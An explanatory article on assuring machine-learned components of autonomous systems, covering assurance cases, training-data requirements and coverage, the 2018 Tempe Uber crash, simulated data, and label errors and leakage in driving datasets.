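# Assuring the learning algorithm, training data and software toolkits behind an autonomous AI system

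## What has to be assured when a system learned its behaviour from data?

An autonomous system uses artificial intelligence (AI) to choose its own course of action, including in situations nobody programmed it for. Examples include self-driving cars, robots that assist patients, and programs that monitor social media and raise security alerts. Most of these systems get some of their behaviour from machine learning. Engineers collect examples, and a computer procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows.

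Assurance means gathering and arranging evidence that justifies confidence in a system, but it is weaker than a guarantee. According to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), autonomous systems are worth having because they can respond to the unexpected, but this ability also makes their behaviour hard to assure. How much evidence a system needs depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many copies will run and for how long. A few trial vehicles on a closed track need less evidence than an airliner that will cross the Atlantic for decades.

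Engineers set out the evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Process evidence covers whether the developers had sound procedures and followed them, as well as the supplier's record. Product evidence comes from testing the system and later observing it in service. A case normally needs both, because good procedures can still produce a bad product and tests cover only what the testers tried. Dstl adds that a case containing no unfavourable evidence should worry the reader, because testers who found nothing wrong probably did not look hard enough.

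### A pedestrian detector, from data to brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a camera-based pedestrian detector that can trigger the emergency brakes of a simulated car on rural roads, along with its full safety case. A radar tracks objects ahead. When one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network (a model made of layers of simple arithmetic, with many adjustable numbers called weights) processes the camera image and marks any pedestrian in it. A further check rejects inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a pedestrian detection passes this check, the car brakes at full power. SMIRK assists a human driver, so it is not fully autonomous, but a self-driving car needs much the same component and has no driver to act when it misses a pedestrian.

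The detector can miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. It can also mistake something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone, for a person and make the car brake. This can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

Borg and colleagues set numerical limits for both hazards. Within 80 metres the detector had to identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy, and within 50 metres it could miss no more than 7 per cent. It could produce at most one false detection per thousand images. In 99 per cent of runs of five consecutive images, it could miss a given pedestrian no more than once. The camera supplies ten images a second, so if the network had to judge every frame, one false detection per thousand would mean one every 100 seconds, which drivers would not accept. If the limit is tolerable, it is only because the radar filters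 out nearly everything first. The five-image rule is stricter than the 7 per cent limit if misses are independent. A detector that missed exactly 7 per cent of the time would then miss a pedestrian in two or more images out of five in about 4 per cent of runs, while the rule allows 1 per cent.

Building such a component starts with images that cover the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. A person (or, for synthetic images, the simulator) labels each image with the right answer, here a box around each pedestrian. The engineers then divide the data into training data to fit the model, validation data to tune choices during development, and test data to measure the finished model. Dstl compares reusing the training data for the test to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers.

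Next the engineers choose a type of model and a loss function, the formula that scores how wrong an output is. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives a plain account of what follows in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The learning algorithm runs the model on labelled examples, measures the difference between output and label, and adjusts the weights to shrink it. In symbols, training searches for the weights θ that minimise

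(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is the i-th of n training images, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output and L is the loss function. (Other kinds of learning replace the labels. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model practises in an environment, often a simulated one, and training adjusts it according to rewards.)

The formula does not include the safety requirement, which was that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. This requirement can affect the weights only through the choice of images, the labels, the type of model, the loss function and the search settings. If the loss function L penalises a missed pedestrian and a false detection equally, training will accept one in exchange for avoiding the other, regardless of how the specification treats fatalities.

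After training, engineers run the model on the test data. If it passes, they often change it slightly before it goes into the car. Training takes far more computing power than a car can carry, so they convert the model for a smaller chip, which may store its numbers less precisely. They then connect the converted model to the camera, radar and brakes, test the whole system, and put it into service. From then on, the car only performs inference, which means running the trained model on new images.

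Engineers use software toolkits written by other people for nearly all of these steps. Data loaders feed in the images, machine-learning frameworks do the training, and converters and compilers prepare the trained model for the car.

### Why the usual chain of evidence breaks

Developers of conventional safety-critical software record how the code follows from the requirements. They break down each requirement on the whole vehicle into requirements on its software, then into more detailed ones, and write particular lines of code to meet each detailed requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that civil aviation requires these links to be traceable in both directions. An assessor must be able to find the code and tests for any requirement, and the requirement that justifies any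 line of code.

Tracing requirements to code and tests helps engineers find and fix errors. If a line of code never runs during any of the tests derived from the requirements, either it does something nobody asked for or there is a gap in the tests or requirements. When a test fails, engineers can trace the failure back to the line that needs fixing.

None of this works for the pedestrian detector. Its code is a short sequence of multiplications and additions that runs the same way for every image, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly chosen input executed 100 per cent of such code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the detector works. Its behaviour depends on the weights, which training set all together, so nobody can identify the ones responsible for detecting a child half hidden by a parked car. If the detector misses that child, the engineers can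 add images or change the loss and retrain it, but they have no line of code to correct.

The difficulty starts with the requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) observed that when an application needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot turn its requirements into detailed ones. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, and if somebody could, there would be little reason to use machine learning.

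Much of the requirement is encoded in the training data, but only implicitly, so neither developers nor users can review it directly. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, treats this as the central difficulty. A reviewer who reads "detect pedestrians by day and by night" can object that dusk is missing, but would find the same gap much harder to notice in SMIRK's 185 gigabytes of annotated images.

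Dmitriev and colleagues suggest treating the trained model as the detailed specification, which keeps part of the usual traceability. The code that carries out the model's arithmetic can then be traced to the model, and only the link from the model to the requirements that people wrote is missing. They argue that aviation's existing rules can accommodate this gap for software of low criticality.

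A trained detector with fixed weights should give the same output for the same image, apart from small hardware effects. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic", then discusses models whose outputs vary even when the input is identical. That variation comes from sampling, as in programs that generate text. For a detector, the evidence is statistical, because its performance on the road is inferred from how many pedestrians it finds in a sample of images.

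Conventional safety engineering also concentrates on malfunctions, but a learned component can be dangerous without malfunctioning. The camera can work and the code can run as written, and the detector can still miss someone because its perception is not good enough. Borg and colleagues point out that a car can meet the established functional-safety standard and still be hazardous in this way.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard, lists low-level design that cannot be traced directly to functional needs as one reason for new rules. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still treats traceability from the operating conditions down to the neural network as a key open challenge. In place of this traceability, EASA proposes learning assurance, which consists of planned activities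 that show, to an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work on new inputs.

### Dividing the problem

If there is no single way to trace a system's behaviour back to its requirements, the evidence has to come from the things that produced the behaviour. Dstl names four of them: the algorithm, the data, the software toolkits and the computing hardware. It also covers integration into a system and protection against attackers. Data, algorithms and hardware each get a chapter, but the toolkits get only a couple of sentences in the algorithms chapter, which say that toolkits control the output and so need to be trusted too. Dstl does not explain how to establish that trust.

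SCSC divides the same ground into five views of a computation, with 19 objectives spread across them.

| View | What it covers | Applied to the pedestrian detector | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | The data, or the simulated environment, used for training | Do the images include dusk, rain and people standing still? | 4 |
| Task | What the system needs from the algorithm, and how to measure it | Is a 7 per cent miss rate the right limit, and on which images? | 7 |
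| Algorithm | The type of model, its settings and the training process | Does the loss treat a miss as worse than a ghost? | 4 |
| Software | The code and libraries, in development and again in operation | Did the framework compute what the engineers intended? | 2 |
| Hardware | The processors, in development and again in operation | Does the car's chip give the same answers as the training machine? | 2 |

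The views overlap, and SCSC gives them little significance beyond their use in identifying objectives. Still, they improve on Dstl's division in two ways. Software and hardware each appear twice, because the programs and processors that train a model are often different from those that run it, and the task view treats measurement as a separate subject. SCSC lists four places where errors arise: the data, the way steps combine into an algorithm, the supporting library or toolkit, and the machine that runs them. These correspond roughly to the four views other than task, but a mistake in the task view, such as a badly chosen performance measure, can conceal errors in any of the others.

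The five views come from the third edition, published in January 2022. The second edition, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2020), had already moved adaptation, meaning changes to the algorithm after it enters service, out of this group and into a separate level on system architecture. The fourth edition, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (February 2024), keeps the third edition's statement of aim and scope. In a companion volume, also titled *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), SCSC explains that it dropped the appendices comparing its objectives with other guidance because it was by then confident in the content. University of York guidance on the safety of autonomous systems refers readers to the third edition as a complementary source of best practice.

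### Why a fault can stay hidden

Faults in a learned system can be silent, meaning that they produce wrong results with no visible sign. A fault in conventional software often causes a crash or an impossible value, but a faulty detector still returns boxes and scores in the right format. Because training involves chance and developers judge success by an average, wrong code can appear to work. The model is somewhat worse than it should be, but nobody knows how good it should be. SCSC doubts that all such failures can be detected from outside the algorithm. The model's confidence score is an unreliable warning because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

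Some faults show only under a rare condition. If that condition occurs in one image in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 images has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it. An attacker can exploit this gap in testing by planting a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

More testing would help, but every test needs a test oracle, a means of knowing the correct output. A few lines of code can check the output of a sorting program, but a person usually has to look at a street scene and decide what it shows. People also disagree about cases such as someone walking beside a bicycle, who might be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Engineers therefore cannot generate a million new images and have a computer check the results.

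The test images may have the same fault as the training images, because both often come from the same cameras, labellers and preparation software. If the labellers consistently skipped people in wheelchairs, the detector will learn to miss them and the test will count those misses as correct. For the most critical algorithms, Dstl recommends that an independent team do the testing with independent data, which means paying for much of the collection and labelling a second time.

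## What must be shown about the training data?

Each labelled image specifies the correct output for one input. For example, a box around a child on a dark verge in effect requires the detector to report a pedestrian at that location in that image. The training images together therefore act as a specification, but only a partial one, because they show a finite number of scenes and the camera will record others. Nobody has written down what the detector should do in those other scenes, and its behaviour there depends on how the learning algorithm generalises from its examples.

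In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) want developers to write explicit data requirements that people can review, and warn that letting the data define the task causes trouble with rare events such as accidents. Developers may still be tempted to let the data define the task because it spares them the work of writing requirements.

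These requirements are derived from earlier ones on the system and the model. For example, the car might be required to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when it is 50 metres from the crossing. Engineers turn this into measurable requirements for the model, such as that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The data requirements then state what the images and labels must be like for a model to learn this. Developers have to show that the data requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. The data only have to make a safe model possible, because, as Hawkins and colleagues accept, data alone cannot guarantee one.

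### Four criteria

Hawkins and colleagues sort data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Relevance means that the data match the setting in which the model will work. For an object detector on a car, one suggested requirement is that every image come from a camera positioned as it would be on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views. Images for a car that will drive in Europe should also show the road furniture of the countries where it will be used. Relevance can be interpreted too narrowly, though. SCSC points out that a model for British traffic signs may become more robust if it also trains on signs from other countries.

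Completeness means that the data cover the conditions the model will face. A car that drives at all hours needs images taken in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and on streets lit by lamps. The operational design domain defines these conditions. In aviation, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, the domain's parameters and their ranges determine the data requirements and later serve as the standard for checking the data. EASA does not prescribe a method for choosing the parameters, so teams can reach different lists for the same task. The paper's own method produced a more detailed domain for a collision-avoidance system than earlier attempts for the same use.

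Training data is accurate if its labels and measurements match reality. If the detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, labellers need to know which part of the body to mark. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part closest to the roadway. Without such a rule, two careful labellers could mark positions more than 50 centimetres apart for someone pushing a pram. EASA lists less obvious sources of error, including using a different camera in development than in service, relying on a single source, and removing outliers that may be genuine but unusual cases.

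Balance is about how many examples there are of each kind. A dataset can contain equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians and still have too few examples of some other kind, such as night scenes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. An average can hide the effect of such an imbalance. Suppose that a detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians by day but only 70 per cent at night, and that night scenes make up 6.4 per cent of the test. It finds 93.4 per cent overall, which would pass a 93 per cent minimum like SMIRK's. A balance requirement for the detector might therefore be that at least a third of the pedestrian images show night scenes, with separate results for day and night.

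### Source, independence and version control

A dataset that meets all four criteria on paper may still deserve little trust if its origin is unknown. SCSC asks for a documented collection process that accounts for conditions such as the weather. If the data come from an outside supplier, an attacker could have planted malicious samples, so a checksum can be used to confirm that the download is authentic. An honest supplier can also cause problems, for instance by using a common term such as "speed" in a different sense.

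Developers who reuse a dataset have to explain why it suits the new purpose. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of JAAD, an open collection of pedestrian videos. It has extensive labels and shows pedestrians in many poses, but it covers a limited range of crossing types, which a team using it would need to justify. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to log all such decisions and the reasons for them.

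Assurance also requires evidence that the software used to prepare the data works correctly. SCSC compares this software to a programming tool that can insert errors into the finished product, because a mistake in resizing images or filling in missing values affects everything the model learns. SCSC also recommends keeping the raw data so that engineers can repeat the preparation if they find a mistake.

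Guidance differs on how independent the test data must be. SCSC's definitions allow the data used for independent assurance to overlap with the developers' data. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the training or validation sets. This rule is still weak for video, because consecutive frames count as different data points even when they are nearly identical.

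Hawkins and colleagues go further and hide the final set, which they call verification data, from the developers. If developers learn that the detector misses one particular cyclist in fog, they can add that image to the training data and find a model that gets it right without fixing the wider weakness. Unlike the developers, the people who gather the verification data try to find realistic ways to make the model fail. They might look for a car using high beam in fog on a rainy, icy day while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the road. That scene lies within the operating domain, but ordinary driving would almost never supply it.

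Training data needs version control because it acts as a specification. Replacing a thousand images changes what is required of the detector, even if every written document stays the same. EASA therefore wants each dataset to be unambiguously traceable to its source, with every intermediate operation reproducible. SCSC thinks standard version-control tools will probably be adequate, although they may not suit the volume of training data or how quickly it changes. The JARVIS project developed digital assistants for airborne use, air traffic control and airports. Its *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026) applies similar controls throughout a dataset's life, including maintenance after the first model is finished.

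### Counting the operational design domain

To argue that the data cover the operational design domain, engineers can turn the domain into a grid. They list the factors that vary, divide each into levels, and count the samples in every combination. EASA describes the same procedure geometrically, with one dimension for each operating parameter and a count of the data points in each small box, or hypercube. Developers must divide continuous quantities such as brightness into bands and justify their choice of bands. If the "night" band runs from dusk to pitch darkness, a hundred images taken at dusk will make it look covered even if none were taken in darker conditions.

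Hawkins and colleagues work through a system that reads road signs. It has to distinguish 43 types of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather, with eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign something else hides). Full coverage means having every combination:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

The grid makes gaps easy to find. It might show that the data contain no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team can then collect such an image or explain why its absence is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems will never have a complete grid.

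A cheaper target, borrowed from software testing, is pairwise coverage. Every pair of levels from two different factors must appear together at least once, but one image can cover several pairs. A picture of a stop sign at noon in heavy snow with no occlusion covers six. There are 1,107 pairs in all:

(43 × 7) + (43 × 7) + (43 × 8) + (7 × 7) + (7 × 8) + (7 × 8) = 1,107

At least 344 images are needed, since each of the 43 signs has to appear at each of the eight levels of occlusion. That number is enough if the time and weather for each image are chosen carefully.

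| | Every combination | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Items to cover | 16,856 | 1,107 |
| Fewest images | 16,856 | 344 |
| Fewest images after adding a fifth factor with five levels | 84,280 | 344 |

The smallest set of images that gives pairwise coverage leaves out 48 of every 49 combinations. This is often tolerable in conventional software, where many bugs appear as soon as two particular settings coincide. It is riskier with images. Dusk, rain and occlusion each make a sign harder to see, and a model may identify the sign under any two of these conditions but not all three. Pairwise coverage makes sense as a minimum, with fuller coverage of the combinations that a hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

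One image per cell also proves very little about performance. Suppose the sign reader, like SMIRK, were allowed to miss at most 7 per cent of signs. To show this for one cell with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 42 independent images with no misses. Doing the same for every cell would take 707,952 test images, in addition to the training images.

### A situation with no cell: the Tempe crash

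A full grid shows only that the data cover the factors somebody listed. If the list omits where pedestrians cross the road, a team could fill every cell with people on marked crossings, and the grid would look complete even though the data included nobody crossing elsewhere.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved an omission of this kind. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

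The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. The system used the label to predict where an object was heading. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and treated unknown objects as stationary. Each time the label changed, the system also discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road.

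The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms and give the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking down and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, lists the conditions in which Uber allowed testing in the Tempe area. These covered speed, road type, lighting, weather and the state of the road surface, but not how pedestrians behave. Uber allowed testing at night on dry city streets at up to 45 mph, so the crash happened in conditions it had approved.

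A specification gap, where no requirement mentions a situation, is different from a data gap, where a requirement mentions it but the data contain too few examples. The failure to anticipate jaywalking was a specification gap. The system could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but not to one elsewhere. It could still project a pedestrian's path from their speed and direction if it consistently recognised them as a pedestrian, but in this case it never did. More images of people crossing mid-block might have improved recognition, but they could not have added the missing goal to the design.

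Lack of experience does not explain the omission either. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. The company also covered jaywalkers in operator training. Someone comparing the operator training with the software design could have found the gap without collecting new data.

The cause of the changing labels is less clear. They might reflect a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of people wheeling bicycles across traffic at night, but the NTSB does not attribute them to the data. It says in one passage that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, but in another it treats recognition as a separate weakness and notes that the system could identify pedestrians.

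After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and keep an object's history when its label changed. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a later version and reported that this version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version also contained other changes, so we cannot tell from the replay how much any one of them contributed.

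The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight were among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. A driverless car has no operator to respond, so its developers have to find the missing factors beforehand. Besides doing hazard analysis, they can look for conditions missing from the grid in incident reports, training manuals and unusual samples in the data.

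### Synthetic and simulated data

Some situations the training data should cover are too dangerous to stage on a real road, such as a young child stepping in front of a fast car. Developers can instead alter existing samples or generate new ones in a simulator. Hawkins and colleagues describe photographing an object under one controlled light and then computing how it would look under many others. For a medical scanner that must tolerate tilted images, developers can rotate each X-ray one degree at a time, up to the required 15 degrees, and keep the original diagnosis as the label.

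Simulation covers the situations its makers knew about, so it helps with data gaps but does little for specification gaps. A simulated town in which everyone uses the crosswalk would have repeated the Tempe omission, however much data it produced. For reinforcement learning, SCSC warns that a model can learn the wrong behaviour if the simulated environment responds inaccurately to its actions.

Simulated images also have their own flaws. Hawkins and colleagues consider a dataset in which a large share of the hazardous scenes come from a simulator because real ones are scarce. A model trained on it could learn the simulator's visual artefacts instead of the features that make a scene hazardous. It would then do well on simulated tests but badly on the road.

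To show that simulated data is realistic enough, developers have to identify where the simulation differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety. They can ask experts to inspect a random sample of the images, and they should record the simulator's settings so that others can reproduce the data. The simulator may need separate approval. A more direct check is to run the same scene in simulation and in reality. After the Tempe crash, Volvo's simulations suggested that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then recreated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before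 hitting it. This agreement is evidence that the simulation is realistic for similar scenes, but not for different conditions such as rain or a crowded pavement.

EASA accepts synthetic data for testing mainly as a supplement. Ideally, the test set consists of real data, with synthetic samples added for cases such as flight at or beyond an aircraft's limits. SMIRK's results come from simulated images, so by that standard they are evidence only about a simulated car.

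EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing high-fidelity model. The collision-avoidance system in the 2025 aviation paper shows why this is reasonable. It uses a huge table of precalculated advice for pilots, which engineers compress with neural networks to fit on an aircraft's computer. The table defines the correct answers, so data generated from it cannot be unrealistic. The compression still loses some information, and the paper describes a hybrid design, Safety Net, that reduces the memory needed while keeping the advice correct.

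### Can completeness be measured?

Training data are complete when every condition is present, and representative when conditions occur in the right proportions. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* sets an assurance objective that the data be sufficiently representative of the operating environment and scenarios. In objective DM-07, EASA asks applicants to verify the data throughout their preparation and suggests ways of checking both properties.

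Standard statistical tests can compare the times of day or brightness levels in a dataset with those expected in service. EASA warns that such checks may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a program that estimates how likely a dataset is to have come from the intended conditions. Developers can test the program without labels by giving it data from inside and outside those conditions.

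EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find methods that applicants could use. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed it in May 2024. They drew on more than 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers experiments on transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

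Their methods included principal component analysis, which reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that people can look for empty regions on a plot. Such a plot can miss a gap along a discarded dimension. Entropy, a measure of how much information a sample contains, can point to regions so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them. Another method, neuron coverage, measures which parts of the trained network the data activate.

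In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report that almost no tools exist specifically for measuring completeness or representativeness. No method they tested could isolate even a few of the factors they had identified. None was good enough to use alone, and all gave fuzzy information that experts had to interpret. Methods for classification systems were reasonably mature, but those for transcription were much less so, and the experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. Two attempts to reduce the effect of unbalanced data on the drone system did not clearly improve how well the model handled new inputs.

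Better tools may help with some of this. A more basic obstacle is that an objective measurement requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what can happen in service, as Galibert and colleagues point out, and a developer who knew that would have little need for the measurement.

They also found that the two properties conflict. A representative dataset has too few rare scenes for a model to learn from, and adding more of them makes it unrepresentative. For test data, engineers can avoid this conflict by measuring performance on each kind of scene separately, then weighting the results by how often they expect each kind in service. The weights are also estimates and need supporting evidence.

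The project gave EASA a table to help developers choose among the methods, but EASA had hoped it would say how and when to use each one. Galibert and colleagues describe the table as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant can use the table to justify a choice of methods, but still has to persuade an assessor that the data are complete enough.

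## How do accidental errors in data go unnoticed?

Some numbers for the earlier example of labellers who skip people in wheelchairs show how a serious failure can hide behind a good test score. Suppose a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in wheelchairs. The labellers, who also labelled the training data, took "pedestrian" to mean someone on foot and drew no boxes around the wheelchair users. The detector finds 9,700 of the 9,800 labelled people and none of the others. Its recall, the share of people present that it finds, then depends on who does the counting:

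Measured recall: 9,700 / 9,800 = 99.0%

True recall: 9,700 / 10,000 = 97.0%

Recall for wheelchair users: 0 / 200 = 0%

Even if the missing boxes were added to the test set, this detector would still pass a limit like SMIRK's, which allows it to miss 7 per cent of pedestrians, because it misses 3 per cent overall. Its failure to detect wheelchair users shows only if someone reports their results separately, which requires labels that identify them. Few public datasets have such labels, according to *PMMA* (2026), which presents more than 28,000 images of people using wheelchairs, walkers and other mobility aids.

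The faulty test also gives a better detector a lower score. A detector that found the same 9,700 people and all 200 wheelchair users would have the same measured recall, but the test would wrongly count the 200 extra detections as false. An engineer comparing the two detectors on test scores would choose the one that misses wheelchair users.

### How many labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five paid online workers examined each one (or a sample, for the two largest datasets). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick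 sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the program didn't flag.

Scattered errors like these lower the test score slightly, and developers can easily mistake the shortfall for a weakness in the model. If 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 94 per cent, and a model that has learned the labellers' habitual errors can score higher. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this. On the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models, but a small increase in the proportion of mislabelled examples, 6 per cent in one ImageNet comparison, would have put a smaller model ahead of a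 larger one.

Every picture in those image datasets has a label, which may be wrong, but in driving data the more common mistake is an object with no label. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) searched 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft and found errors in 32 of them, even though a commercial vendor had labelled and checked the scenes. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the car recording the scene.

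More recent audits have relabelled whole datasets. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), people marked every visible object in two sets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. At least 11 people then voted on what each object was.

| Dataset | Original boxes | Missing boxes, all sizes | Missing boxes, large and clear objects only |
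|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 22,710 | 961 |
| COCO | 36,781 | 16,219 | 2,685 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 5,249 | 2,229 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 3,654 | 761 |

The last column counts objects at least 40 pixels tall for which the votes gave a probability of 80 per cent or more. The gap between the two counts is very large for KITTI, partly because its makers left some regions unlabelled and marked them "don't care", so it would be unfair to call all 22,710 missing boxes mistakes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had already made a fairer count for KITTI's pedestrians in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, leaving out those regions and very small figures. In 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels, they found 228 people with no box and 156 with a badly placed one. With the strictest settings, 42 people still had no box. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*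 (2026) reports a separate check of 97 KITTI images, covering all types of object, which added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41. Nearly all the additions were cars, typically distant or partly hidden.

The new labels changed the detectors' scores substantially. Penquitt and colleagues used average precision, which combines missed and false detections into one number out of 100. A detector fine-tuned on KITTI scored 74.7 on the dataset's original labels and 26.7 on the new ones. A general-purpose detector, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. It had probably been finding real objects that the original labels missed, and these were counted as false detections. The fine-tuned detector's score fell partly because it had learned to follow KITTI's "don't care" convention, so labelling mistakes don't explain the whole drop.

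### Unclear rules

Many wrong labels start with ambiguous instructions. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts on automated driving from six companies and four research institutes. One recalled that the guidelines told labellers to mark "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word, and that nobody was sure whether a person on a scooter qualified. Another had worked with a list of object types, drawn up in the United States, that had no entry for trams. An annotation expert, by contrast, complained of guidelines that were 140 pages long.

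The car maker usually writes the requirements, but these may pass through several suppliers before reaching the labellers, who often do not know what the data is for. Saeeda and colleagues also heard that labellers approved the suggestions of automatic labelling tools without really checking them, and that reviewing everything by hand costs too much. We can learn from the interviews how errors arise, but not how often.

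If labellers interpret a rule differently from one another, their errors are scattered and the model looks somewhat worse on borderline cases, where developers expect it to struggle anyway. If they all adopt the same wrong interpretation, the model learns it and scores well on test data labelled the same way. This is more dangerous, and a single contractor with a clear but mistaken labelling rule can easily cause it.

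### Faulty processing

Labels can also be wrong because of how the sensor data was handled. A spinning laser scanner on a car takes about a tenth of a second per sweep to measure distances all around it. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. Driving datasets normally give the positions of all objects at one reference time per sweep, but the laser may have hit a vehicle earlier or later. A labeller who fits a box tightly around the laser points therefore puts a moving vehicle in the wrong place.

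Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place for this reason. They examined ten sequences each from the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and from a private dataset. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel, grew with speed, and affected nearby objects at least as much as distant ones. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the ten with the fastest traffic, so errors are probably smaller across that dataset as a whole.

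If the same procedure displaces both the training and test labels, a model that reproduces the displacement is scored as correct. Errors in resizing or colour conversion go unnoticed in the same way when one program prepares both sets, because the model isn't given correctly prepared images until it is used in a car.

To see how much such errors could matter, Justo Miro and colleagues added random position errors of a similar size to the Argoverse 2 evaluation labels. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop about twice its lead over an earlier rival. This shows that the score is sensitive to label positions, but it is weaker evidence about the original fault. That fault was systematic, so if a model were trained on the same displaced boxes, its score might drop little or not at all.

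### Leakage into the test set

Leakage occurs when a model's test result benefits from information that would not help it in service, often because test data got into the training set. Suppose engineers building a detector have only a few images of wheelchair users and copy each one ten times to balance the dataset. If they then split the data into training and test sets, copies of the same image will end up in both. The detector can then pass the test by memorizing those images.

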